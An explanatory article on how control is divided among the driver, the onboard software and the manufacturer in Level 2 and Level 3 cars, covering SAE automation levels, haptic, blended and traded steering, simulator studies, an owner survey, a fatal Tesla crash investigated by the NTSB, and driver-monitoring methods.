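# Shared control in semi-autonomous cars: the driver, the car's software and the manufacturer's remote updates

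## What are the driver, the car's software and the manufacturer each doing?

A semi-autonomous car can steer, accelerate and brake by itself for part of a trip, but it still needs a human driver. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise are well-known systems of this kind. Mercedes-Benz is opening another, MB.Drive Assist Pro, to early users in selected Californian cities in December 2026 (Walford, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, 2026).

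The driver of a semi-autonomous car sits at the wheel and can step in. The onboard software uses readings from cameras and other sensors to control steering, acceleration and braking. The manufacturer wrote that software, usually long before the trip, and can replace it with an over-the-air update, which the car receives wirelessly instead of at a workshop.

Asking which of the three is "in control" quickly causes confusion. The field takes most of its vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote with the standards body ISO. SAE International discourages using "control" without qualification because engineers, lawyers and the public use the word differently. It borrows the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's rule that anyone who uses the word should first state how much a human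 designer fixed beforehand and how much authority the people and computers on the spot still have. In a car, a party's authority is how much of the car's actual motion its input determines when the parties disagree. If the driver steers left while the software steers right, the car's path shows which had more authority.

### The driving task and its layers

The driving task is everything the driver or the car's software must do, moment by moment, to drive in traffic. SAE International divides it into six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings and deciding how to respond to each object or event; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing the destination, route and departure time is not part of the task.

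That boundary comes from an older scheme. In 1985 the psychologist John Michon sorted driving into three layers, which engineers still use. The top layer is planning the trip. The middle layer is choosing manoeuvres, which means deciding whether to overtake, when to change lanes and what speed suits the road. The bottom layer is making the small corrections to steering, throttle and brake that keep a car in its lane, most of which an experienced driver makes without thinking. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) describes route planning as slow work that needs no real-time response, and manoeuvres as tasks that take a few seconds each. The small corrections take fractions of a second. SAE International's driving task covers only the middle and bottom layers.

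Information also has to pass between the layers. A driver who is running late overtakes more readily, and one who knows that the road is icy steers and brakes more gently. In a conventional car, one person does all this without noticing. In a semi-autonomous car, one party may have the knowledge while the other acts, as when the driver knows about an appointment but the software works the pedals. Monkhouse and colleagues tried to adapt an old diagram of vehicle control by splitting the box marked "driver" into a human half and a machine half. They found the result cluttered, but it showed a stark difference in how the two halves perceive the same surroundings. They suggest looking for hazards in that difference, particularly when the human and the machine share the task or hand it over.

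### Who watches the road

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, according to who does which part of the task.

- **Level 0:** the driver does everything. Emergency braking does not change this, because a momentary intervention relieves the driver of nothing.
- **Level 1:** the software takes over either steering or speed for a sustained period. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance to the car in front, is the familiar case.
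- **Level 2 (partial automation):** the software takes over both steering and speed, while the driver watches the road.
- **Level 3 (conditional automation):** the software does the whole driving task under set conditions, and a person must take over when asked.
- **Level 4:** the software also copes with its own failures, if need be by bringing the car to a safe stop.
- **Level 5:** the software does all this wherever a typical human driver could manage.

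Levels 2 and 3 can feel identical to the driver, since the car steers and keeps its distance in both, but they differ in the driver's duty to watch the road. Level 2 software cannot recognise or respond to some events on the road, so the driver has to watch continuously and take over at once when something goes wrong, whether or not a warning sounds.

Level 3 software must handle everything within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it. The person in the driver's seat does not have to supervise. If the car is about to leave those conditions, the software must detect this, issue a request to take over, and normally keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. The person must stay able to respond, and must also react to an obvious mechanical fault, such as a broken suspension part, which may not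 trigger a request. SAE International does not expect Level 2 software to detect when it is leaving its design conditions and request a takeover in this way. A Level 2 system designed for motorways may keep working on a road with crossings and cyclists, so the driver has to know that it should not be used there.

A level describes the role that the design gives each party, even if someone performs that role badly. According to SAE International, a driver who ignores the road is still the driver. Similarly, a person who has fallen asleep at Level 3 is still the one who must take over. These roles are technical, and the law may divide responsibility differently. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intended the system to do, so an outsider can't establish it by testing the car. ISO publishes the same definitions as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation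 systems* (2021) and has marked them for revision, so the wording may change.

The definitions also set only minimum requirements. Level 2 software must steer and regulate speed, but it may also choose lanes and start overtaking. "Point-to-point" systems like the new Mercedes one aim to assist over a whole trip, which involves many of the decisions in Michon's middle layer. Drivers of two Level 2 cars can therefore make very different numbers of decisions.

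Level 3 has an uncertain future. Mercedes and BMW have given it up for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, a German trade article from November 2026. Volkswagen is moving towards it in China, where it has begun tests in Hefei, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026).

General Motors rejects the Level 3 category. Its Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but look away only briefly. The company plans to lift the limit on looking away, at first on highways, with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. Walford reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026) that GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, denies that this will be Level 3. Anderson distinguishes systems that need a ready human from those that don't, and wants to go straight to the second kind. By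 SAE International's definitions, a highway system that never relies on a ready human is Level 4, so GM is promising a lot. For now, most drivers of these cars have Level 2 systems.

### Sharing and trading

The levels give each party a job but don't specify how their inputs combine when the driver and software both act. To describe that, researchers still use a distinction that Sheridan and Verplank drew in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. When they share control, the computer can make the operator's work easier or achieve more than the operator could alone. When they trade control, the computer can stand by as a backup or replace the operator entirely.

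Adaptive cruise control is an example of trading control, because the driver hands the pedals over to the software and takes them back by touching the brake. A steering assistant that nudges the wheel while the driver is also turning it shares control. This is called haptic shared control if the driver and the software can each sense and resist the other's force. A single car can combine the two, so that driver and software share the steering and trade control of the speed. Automatic emergency braking is also trading, but the software takes over the braking without the driver handing it over.

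Control can be shared or traded, though people often call both "shared control" whenever the driver still has a role. Sharing gives each party some authority over the same movement, in amounts that can vary by degrees, while trading passes authority over that movement from one party to the other in a single step. A driver who uses a hands-free Level 2 system on the motorway has traded away steering and speed but kept the job of watching the road. This division is strange compared with ordinary driving, where the person who watches the road also steers.

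### The manufacturer's part

SAE International names three actors in driving: the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. It leaves out the manufacturer, which is reasonable if the question is who is acting at a given second. But SAE International also lets the manufacturer set the system's requirements, operational design domain, operating characteristics and proper use, and these largely determine what the software will do at that second.

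Under SAE International's definitions, Level 2 software must disengage immediately when the driver requests it. SAE doesn't specify how hard the driver has to pull on the wheel for the pull to count as a request, because its document classifies systems and imposes no requirements on them. The manufacturer has to choose this override threshold, the point at which a driver's input cancels or outweighs what the software is doing, within whatever limits the law sets.

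Many cars let the driver choose between a near and a far following distance, but the manufacturer decides what "near" means. At 90 km/h a car covers 25 metres a second, so a gap of 1.2 seconds is 30 metres and a gap of two seconds is 50. The manufacturer also decides how far above the speed limit the driver may set the system, and how long the driver may look away before the driver monitoring (sensors and software that judge whether the driver is attentive) gives a warning. Factors other than engineering also influence such choices. SAE International notes that limits on where a system works may reflect revenue and the management of risk.

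The manufacturer makes all of these decisions in advance, for thousands of cars and for situations that nobody at the company has seen. It may also change them after the cars are sold. According to Walford, GM says that over-the-air updates can bring improvements it has validated on one model to others. A manufacturer that can do this continues to have a part in the driving for as long as it supports the car.

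### One overtaking manoeuvre

In this invented example, a car is travelling on a motorway at Level 2, and the driver has set a speed of 120 km/h. A lorry ahead is doing 90 km/h, so the car slows down and follows it. Another car is 70 metres back in the overtaking lane, approaching at 140 km/h.

| Decision | Driver, now | Software, now | Manufacturer, months ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to overtake | Taps the indicator, accepts a proposal, or simply lets it happen | In some designs, proposes or starts the manoeuvre | Chose the design, and how slow a lorry must be to trigger it |
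| When to pull out | Checks the mirrors and can hold the car back | Measures the traffic and picks the moment | Set the conditions for pulling out |
| How fast to pass | Set the cruising speed earlier in the trip | Calculates the acceleration | Capped speed and acceleration |
| How large a gap to leave | May choose "near" or "far" | Measures and keeps the gap | Defined each setting and the smallest permitted gap |
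| When to abort | At any time, by steering, braking or cancelling | Breaks off if the sensors register a conflict | Wrote the criteria for breaking off, and the override threshold |

When the car is ready to pull out, the approaching car is 50 km/h faster, or about 14 metres a second, so it will cover the 70 metres in five seconds if neither car changes speed. If the manufacturer's rule requires a gap of six seconds, the software waits and the other car goes by. If the rule requires only four, the software pulls out, and the approaching car probably has to brake. The lorry, the traffic and the driver are the same in both cases. The software picks the moment in the sense that it measures the gap and applies the rule, but people at the manufacturer, who are not in the car, choose whether the rule is four seconds or six.

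The driver's column consists mostly of a veto, which the driver can use at every stage of the manoeuvre. The veto helps only if the driver notices the problem, and in this example the driver has about five seconds to look in the mirror, judge the other car's speed, realise that the software is about to pull out, and intervene. The software may also have missed something that the driver can see, such as a motorcycle half hidden behind the approaching car. In that case, the driver steers back towards the lorry's lane while the software is still steering out of it. Whether a light pull on the wheel is enough to bring the car back depends on the override threshold, so the manufacturer also affects how well the driver's veto works.

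### Seconds, months and versions

During the overtaking manoeuvre, which takes well under a minute, the division of control can change from one second to the next. It also changes more slowly, over months of use, as the driver builds a mental model of what the system can do, what it will do next and where it fails. After a hundred clean overtakes, the driver may glance at the mirror less often. A driver who has learned that the car handles short slip roads badly may take over before each one. Both habits change how the work is divided, although the software is the same as on the first day.

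The division changes again with each new version of the software. Suppose an update changes the rule for pulling out from six seconds to four. The controls look the same, and the system is still Level 2. A driver who has learned over several months that the car waits in such traffic, and who skipped the release notes, may discover the change only when the car pulls out.

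## How do driver and software share the wheel and the pedals?

In the overtaking example, the driver steers right, back towards the lorry's lane, while the software is still steering left to pull out. Suppose the software's target for the steering wheel is 4 degrees to the left (+4) and the driver's is 2 degrees to the right (−2). Where the car goes depends on how the manufacturer combined the two inputs. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes two ways of sharing the steering. Haptic control works through forces on the wheel, while in blended control a computer mixes the two commands. The alternative to shared control is traded control.

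### Haptic, blended and traded steering

In a haptic design, a motor turns the steering wheel and the driver feels it. The simplest version applies a torque, or turning force, proportional to the gap between the software's target angle and the wheel's actual angle:

software's torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle)

If the stiffness is 0.1 newton metres per degree, a driver who holds the wheel at −2 degrees is 6 degrees from the target and feels 0.6 newton metres pulling left. On an ordinary steering wheel, that is like a 300-gram weight hanging from the rim, so the driver can easily resist it.

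The wheel comes to rest where the two torques balance. If the driver's arms also act like a spring, and we ignore the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel, the resting point is a weighted average:

wheel angle = (software's stiffness × software's target + driver's stiffness × driver's target) ÷ (sum of the two stiffnesses)

If the driver's arms are as stiff as the software's spring, the wheel settles at +1, slightly to the left. If the driver tenses up to five times that stiffness, it settles at −1, slightly to the right. The driver can therefore gain authority by pushing harder, without pressing a button or switching anything off. The steering wheel keeps its fixed relation to the road wheels, so the car goes where the wheel points.

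Designers can also vary how strongly the software steers. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a haptic system for teaching advanced driving skills, adds the learner's torque to the software's and has an adjustable level of assistance. At level 100, the motor also cancels out the learner's torque, so the software has full authority over the wheel while the learner holds it.

Blended control removes the fixed relation between the steering wheel and the road wheels. The computer reads the driver's steering as a request and mixes it with its own command:

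angle = a × software's angle + (1 − a) × driver's angle

With a = 0.7, the software's 4 degrees left and the driver's 2 degrees right combine to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−2) = +2.2. The car steers 2.2 degrees left, an angle neither chose, while the driver is holding the wheel to the right. An average can also be worse than either choice. If a motorcycle is straight ahead, and the software steers 4 degrees left to avoid it while the driver steers 4 degrees right, equal weights send the car straight at the motorcycle.

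The car can blend pedal commands in a similar way. Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025), in *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, add the driver's and software's commands together. If the driver's pedal calls for an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and the software contributes −0.4, the car accelerates at 0.6. The driver's input always counts in full, but a large enough contribution from the software can cancel it. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a second controller that penalises the software's own effort. In simulations based on recorded traffic, it intervened less and gave a more comfortable ride than their first controller, but lane changes took longer and traffic flowed a little less steadily.

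Traded control needs no mixing formula, only a switch:

software's authority = 1 while the driver's torque is below the threshold, and 0 once it is above

If the threshold is 0.2 newton metres, a driver who pushes with 0.3 gets −2, and one who pushes with 0.15 gets the software's +4. A low threshold lets a resting hand switch off the software's steering by accident, while a high one forces the driver to push hard on the wheel in an emergency. The manufacturer also has to decide when the software may steer again. According to Wu and colleagues, frequent switching can annoy drivers and make the car perform worse, which is one reason most research on shared control now favours blending.

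### Authority that changes during the drive

No single stiffness or value of a suits every moment. A driver who is looking at a phone needs more help than one who has just noticed a motorcycle that the cameras missed. In much recent work, the division of authority therefore changes while the car is moving.

Several of the lane-changing systems that Wu and colleagues review estimate the danger from surrounding traffic and shift authority between driver and software to match. Another intervenes only when the manoeuvre is about to break a safety limit.

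Other designs treat the driver and the software as players in a game, though not necessarily as opponents. The best steering for each depends on what the other does, so the software must work out both. In a Stackelberg game, the driver moves first and the software calculates its best reply. In a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only its own steering.

Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, apply the Nash version to the seconds in which a driver takes over from the software. Each player has a cost, made up of the car's deviation from a planned path and the player's own steering effort. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how heavily deviations count for the driver, and 1 − α does the same for the software. A player for whom deviations count little will steer little, so changing α moves authority between the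 two without averaging their torques. During the handover,

α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁ × sideways error + k₂ × heading error, 1)

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that the designer chooses. A driver who is exactly on the path gets α = 0.5. If k₁ is 0.5 per metre (an invented value), a driver who is 0.6 metres off the path but pointing the right way gets 0.2. The controller is also predictive: it calculates the best steering for the next 1.5 seconds and updates the calculation every hundredth of a second.

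Shehmar and colleagues simulated lane changes at 120 km/h with a handover lasting five seconds. An abrupt handover produced the largest total error. In a double lane change, giving each party half the authority reduced the error by 10.64%, and the adaptive formula reduced it by a further 14.44%. The simulated drivers also made smaller steering corrections. Each simulated driver was a mathematical model fitted to one of ten people who had driven a simulator, and no people took part in the tests themselves. Nobody has shown how a person reacts to this controller through a real steering wheel.

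The formula has two weaknesses. It never gives the driver more than half the authority until the handover ends, when the driver's share jumps to 100%. It also measures the driver's errors against a planned path, which may be wrong. If the path leads into a motorcycle and the driver swerves to avoid it, the formula counts the swerve as an error and gives the software more authority when it should have less.

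A controller can instead estimate the driver's state. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) presents a model for the first seconds after a handover, when a driver's attention and sense of risk change quickly. The model assumes that people choose sensibly within the limits of what they can perceive and think about, and it updates its estimate of those limits as the driver steers and uses the pedals. In a study with 41 people, it predicted more of the hazardous takeovers than models that didn't adapt, and did so earlier. Its estimates also agreed with eye-tracking measurements. The car's safety system could use such predictions to correct dangerous inputs sooner.

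Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, adapt the software's help to the person's behavior. Before the task begins, the software calculates how several kinds of people would act. One kind ignores the machine, another allows for a machine that is designed to expect this, and so on. During the task, the software compares how the system moves with how it would have moved under each kind of person, giving more weight to recent evidence, to estimate which kind the person is. It then chooses the help that works best across all the kinds, weighted by their probability. In simulation, this worked better than choosing help for only the most likely kind. The tests used simulated people on a standard control problem and a robot arm, so the method is still some way from use in a car. The method also has no category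 for a person who behaves unlike any of the kinds it calculated.

Designers can look for dangerous combinations of driver and software behaviour before anyone drives. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) sets up a game that the software wins only if it can keep the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. If it can't win, the designers can refine the driver model or give the software more actions. For instance, a mild alert may be enough if the software can detect inattention early, but it needs emergency braking for a driver who doesn't respond. A win guarantees safety only for what the modelled driver can do. Hajnorouzi and colleagues built that model from a computer simulation of human thinking, and a real driver may well do something that never occurred in the simulation.

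### A simulator test with silent failures

Few researchers have let people try both shared and traded control in the same study. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) did so at Delft University of Technology in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They wanted to know whether a driver's behaviour shows how much the driver feels in control and responsible, feelings they treat as part of meaningful human control.

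Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and academics, wore virtual-reality headsets and steered along 1.4 kilometres of a two-way country road. The car held 50 km/h, and they could not use the pedals. Other traffic travelled at 40 km/h, so the participants had to keep overtaking by moving into the oncoming lane. Each person made one trip with manual steering and then eight with automated steering, four haptic and four traded, in random order.

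In the haptic version, the driver and the software could both turn the wheel at any time. In the traded version, a push of more than 0.2 newton metres from the driver cut the software's authority to zero. The software's torque gradually returned once the driver had pushed less than that for more than a second. On every automated trip, the software followed a recorded path that at one point led into a motorcyclist, and it gave no warning. The researchers had told the participants that the system might cause collisions and that they would have to intervene.

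Drivers reacted to the failure sooner and took over more often under haptic control than under traded control. The differences were large (1.33 and 1.37 standard deviations), but some of the gap may be due to the method, because the researchers measured both outcomes differently in the two versions. They counted a takeover in traded control when the driver's torque crossed the threshold and disengaged the software, and in haptic control when the driver and the software began to push against each other. They made a similar distinction when measuring reaction time. Two other results are easier to compare. Under haptic control, drivers' strongest push on the wheel was weaker by 0.57 standard deviations, and they stayed further from a collision, measured in time, by 0.35 standard deviations.

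George and colleagues expected haptic control to reduce torque conflict, in which the driver and the software push in opposite directions, but found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.42). After each automated trip, participants also rated seven statements from 1 to 10. The more conflict there had been, the lower they rated the statement that the car had understood their intentions (slope −0.34, p = 0.001).

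This was the only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings that the data confirmed. Conflict didn't reliably predict whether drivers felt they understood the car or were working together with it. One link was the reverse of the prediction, with drivers reporting more control when they had reacted later. A late reaction may need a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control, but the study can't confirm that explanation. Either way, a designer who relied only on drivers' sense of control could favour slow reactions.

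The software in this study followed the same recorded path whatever the driver did, and couldn't detect what the driver intended. George and colleagues infer that careful tuning of the forces may be enough to make drivers feel understood. That would make the car more pleasant to drive, but the feeling would be poor evidence that the car had detected the driver's intentions.

Drivers also seemed to rate haptic control better for having enough control, working together, safety and trust. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of tests. In written comments, drivers complained that readjusting after abrupt takeovers in the traded version took effort. One driver felt that the haptic wheel forced some moves, and so felt less responsible.

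The study is too small and uniform to settle which design is better. Its participants faced no physical danger and drove for about 14 minutes in the main trials. They also met a failure on every automated trip, so they were probably much more alert than someone whose car has worked well for months. The traded version had no warning sounds or takeover requests, and the researchers say that neither version was state of the art.

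### The case for sharing and the case for trading

De Winter and Abbink had debated this in front of students for about ten years before they wrote up the debate with Petermeijer. They agree about what can go wrong when a person supervises a machine. Attention drifts, skills may fade, and some people trust the system too much while others stop using it.

Abbink blames traded control for these problems. The software that steers a car by itself could also guide the wheel while the driver keeps steering, which is called haptic control. The driver would then feel what the software was about to do and could correct it without switching it off. Trading works in aviation, he argues, because pilots, unlike drivers, have long training, strict procedures and usually more time to react. In a simulator experiment he cites, the sensors failed just before a bend. Drivers with haptic control stayed in their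 lane, while all those who had let the car steer by itself went off the road. He accepts trading once the manufacturer takes responsibility for what the software does, but as long as the driver is responsible, he wants the driver to keep steering.

De Winter replies that the benefits of sharing are tiny. In one simulator study, haptic guidance reduced the average distance from the lane centre from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, and drivers with guidance drove faster, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. Drivers may not notice a weak guiding force, so they may not know whether the system is on. If the software is changing lanes while the driver means to stay, they will apply opposing forces to the wheel. Software that predicts the driver's intentions can reduce such conflicts but can't eliminate them.

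His strongest argument concerns emergencies. Using results from a simulator study of automatic steering around a pedestrian, he imagines 1,000 emergencies in which the software acts correctly 99% of the time and steers into danger the other 1%. He expects 10 collisions if the software steers alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Guidance leads to more collisions because drivers often fail to steer well enough even when the software is right. By his calculation, trading is still better if the software is right only 75% of the time. He considers the failure before the bend very rare bad luck.

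These numbers are good evidence for automatic emergency steering, but they provide little evidence about ordinary Level 2 driving. In the experiment, the traded version disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver couldn't interfere, whereas a Level 2 system has to give way when the driver asks. Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the debate because they act only when a person can no longer react in time. De Winter objects that this removes the best example of successful trading from the comparison.

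Abbink's evidence also has a gap. He cites an experiment in which driver and software together kept to the lane better than either did alone. But when the software was tested alone, it was the gentle haptic system with nobody holding the wheel. The experiment didn't include a controller designed to steer by itself.

Petermeijer thinks the choice between trading and sharing control depends on how predictable the road is and how much warning the car can give. On a simple motorway, the software can often warn the driver early enough for a safe handover, so trading works well. In a city, the driver may have to act at once, which favours sharing, or at least keeping hands near the wheel. In a test-track study he took part in, a car steered itself uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over and switched the system off. Those with haptic control could correct the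 steering, but had to push against the motor. They still preferred the haptic version. Petermeijer also warns that there is little evidence for one of Abbink's main claims, that a driver with hands on the wheel will keep thinking about the road.

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the software will improve. In 2022, de Winter cited Mercedes's new Level 3 system as a sign that traded control was advancing. Mercedes has since given up Level 3 for now, Autohaus reported. Most drivers of semi-autonomous cars are still responsible for correcting the software, and Abbink recommends shared control for that situation.

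### Cooperative steering in cars on sale

Manufacturers differ on whether the software keeps helping while the driver steers within the lane. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, calls steering "cooperative" if it does. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with Level 2 systems between August 2023 and March 2024. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were cooperative, while Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise stopped centring the car in its lane when the driver steered.

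The owners watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other and said how their own car would respond. Most owners of all four makes thought that the software would stay on, which was wrong for Tesla and GM cars. All the owners used their systems regularly, but Mueller and colleagues saw no evidence that experience helps owners recognise whether steering is cooperative.

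The design still seemed to influence what owners said they would do. They watched videos of a car with its system switched on, first on an empty road, then passing a pickup and trailer that were touching the lane line, and finally passing the same pickup after it had been weaving. After allowing for what owners would do without the system, those with cooperative systems were 36%, 26% and 29% more likely, respectively, to say they would steer to one side of the lane. They were also 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, and 48% less likely beside the weaving one. On the empty road, their answers about using their hands hardly differed from other owners'.

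Few owners in any group said they would have no hands on the wheel beside the weaving pickup. The figures were 9% for Tesla and 11% for GM, compared with 7% for Ford and 3% for Nissan. Most people in every group said they would use both hands. The survey recorded intentions rather than behavior, and people who like to steer may have chosen different cars. Mueller gives a plausible reason for the difference in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), which is that drivers may hesitate to steer if they have to keep switching the system back on.

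Drivers don't necessarily want a larger share of the work. Between 66% and 76% of each group preferred to let the system handle things on its own, and only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved in steering. Cooperative systems can also irritate drivers if the wheel resists too strongly. Mueller and colleagues describe a compromise in which the wheel resists at first, then quickly yields as the driver keeps turning. Because their survey didn't measure resistance, it doesn't show how much drivers find irritating.

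### Braking, steering and accelerating

A driver can intervene with the brake, the steering wheel or the accelerator, and the software responds differently to each. The table shows how the four systems behaved at the time of the survey, according to Mueller et al. and IIHS. Updates may have changed the systems since.

| Driver's action | Tesla Autopilot | GM Super Cruise | Ford BlueCruise and Nissan ProPILOT Assist |
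|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Switches off until the driver reactivates it | Switches off until the driver reactivates it | Switches off until the driver reactivates it |
| Steers gently within the lane | Stops lane centring until the driver reactivates it | Stops lane centring, but can resume after the driver re-centres the car and stops steering | Keeps helping |
| Accelerates | Gives way until the driver releases the pedal, then resumes | Gives way until the driver releases the pedal, then resumes | Gives way until the driver releases the pedal, then resumes |

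It makes sense to treat the two pedals differently. A driver who brakes has often seen a hazard, and software that accelerated again by itself could undo the braking, whereas a driver who accelerates may only want to get past a lorry more quickly. But if the accelerator can override the software's speed control while the system stays engaged, it does so even when the driver presses it by mistake.

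A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 shows how confusing shared control can become. A Tesla Model 3 went straight on where a residential street ended at a junction and hit a house, killing a person inside and slightly injuring the driver. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, Fortune (2026) reported. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, replied that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He gave the speed as 73 mph (117 km/h) and said the driver was still pressing the pedal after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

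The preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency investigating the crash, support parts of both accounts. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. Data from the car showed that the driver then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. When the NTSB released these findings on 15 July, it had not yet determined the probable cause.

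Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reported that the acceleration had "disabled" the system, but the NTSB used the word "overrode". A system overridden with the accelerator may still be doing part of the driving, whereas a disabled system leaves all of it to the driver. The pedal data show that the driver had authority over the car's speed. In July, the NTSB did not say why the driver had pressed the pedal or whether the software was still steering.

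## How well can a driver supervise software that is driving?

A driver can override the software only after noticing that something is wrong. At Level 2, noticing is the main part of the job.

The best-known account of why people struggle to supervise automation is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which predates these cars and deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers often automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, but leave that operator every task they can't work out how to automate. Automation therefore takes away the easy parts of the work and can make the hard parts harder. An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than average.

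### Why watching is harder than driving

Citing vigilance experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. A motorway changes more than such a display, so half an hour is not a time limit for Level 2 driving. But the supervising driver is watching for mistakes by the software, and good software makes few of them. Bainbridge added that operators stop monitoring effectively when the automation has worked acceptably for a long time. Drivers may therefore supervise software less well as it becomes more reliable.

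Steering by hand avoids some of this, because the driver has to look where the car is going. Bainbridge wrote that operators who control a process manually notice odd readings on the instruments they use for the task, although they may miss changes elsewhere.

The driver also needs to know what is happening around the car and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and it takes time to build. Some of the plant operators Bainbridge describes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the overtaking example, a driver who has been checking the mirror knows that a car is approaching at 140 km/h and will arrive in about five seconds. A driver who looks up only when their own car starts to pull out can see the approaching car but still has to work out its speed.

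Even an attentive driver can't check the software's calculations. A computer processes more factors than a person can, and does so faster, so Bainbridge concluded that a human supervisor can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. In a car, the driver often has to wait for that result. When traffic ahead has stopped, the driver may not know whether the software has detected it until the car brakes or fails to brake. Some cars display the vehicles they have detected, but the driver has to glance at the display to use it.

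Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tyre is slowly losing air and pulling the car to the right. A driver who is steering feels the pull grow. If the software steers against it, the car stays in the middle of the lane, and a driver with no hands on the wheel may learn of the problem only when the software can no longer compensate. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Level 2 software often can't do this, because it can't warn the driver about an obstacle it hasn't detected.

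### The seconds after a failure

Take-over time starts when the car requests a take-over or, in a silent failure, when the software goes wrong. A request alerts the driver that something needs doing, but in a silent failure the take-over time includes the time the driver takes to notice the problem. Level 3 relies mostly on requests, whereas a Level 2 driver has to cope with silent failures, so a reassuring result from an experiment with requests is weak evidence about Level 2.

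The Delft simulator study by George and colleagues tested silent failures, but its participants expected them, so they probably reacted faster than a driver on an ordinary commute would.

At 120 km/h, a car covers 33 metres a second. In this invented example, the software normally starts braking 150 metres before a queue of stationary traffic, but this time it doesn't, and the driver realises this only as the car passes that point. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 79 metres to stop.

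| Driver's delay before braking | Distance covered during the delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 67 metres | Stops 4 metres before the queue |
| 3 seconds | 100 metres | Hits the queue at 73 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 133 metres | Hits the queue at 107 km/h |

A person driving without assistance could have started braking well before the 150-metre point. The supervising driver gave up that margin by letting the software act first, as the system is designed to work.

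The example also shows why researchers need to report the spread of take-over times as well as the average. If nine drivers out of ten need two seconds and the tenth needs four, the average is 2.2 seconds, but the tenth driver crashes at 107 km/h while the others stop in time.

Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the process. Automatic emergency braking provides such a response to some hazards, but a Level 2 car still depends on the driver for the others.

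### How a car monitors its driver

Bainbridge wanted operators to be warned by an alarm when the machine was going wrong. Driver monitoring instead raises an alarm when the driver seems inattentive. It can bring the driver's eyes back to the road, but it can't point out a hazard that the software has missed.

The simplest method of monitoring the driver uses a torque sensor, which measures the turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor registers no force from the driver for a set time, the car gives a reminder. Tesla's Autopilot once relied on this sensor alone, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. A tug on the wheel shows that the driver has responded, but not where the driver is looking. The sensor may also register no force from an attentive driver whose hands rest lightly on the wheel. Industrial plants had a similar problem.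 Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but, as Bainbridge remarked, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

A camera pointed at the driver's face provides better evidence. The monitoring software uses the image to estimate which way the head is turned and, in more capable systems, where the eyes are pointing. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, tests both. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) calls turning the head to look away "owl" movement and moving mainly the eyes "lizard" movement. A system that tracks only the head will miss a driver who faces forward while reading a phone held in front of the instruments.

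The camera also needs a clear view. To earn Euro NCAP points, a system must work in bright daylight and near darkness, with all skin tones, and when the driver wears a face mask. Dark sunglasses, hats, a long fringe, thick eyelash make-up or a hand at the top of the wheel may still prevent eye tracking. Euro NCAP accepts this if the car warns the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped working.

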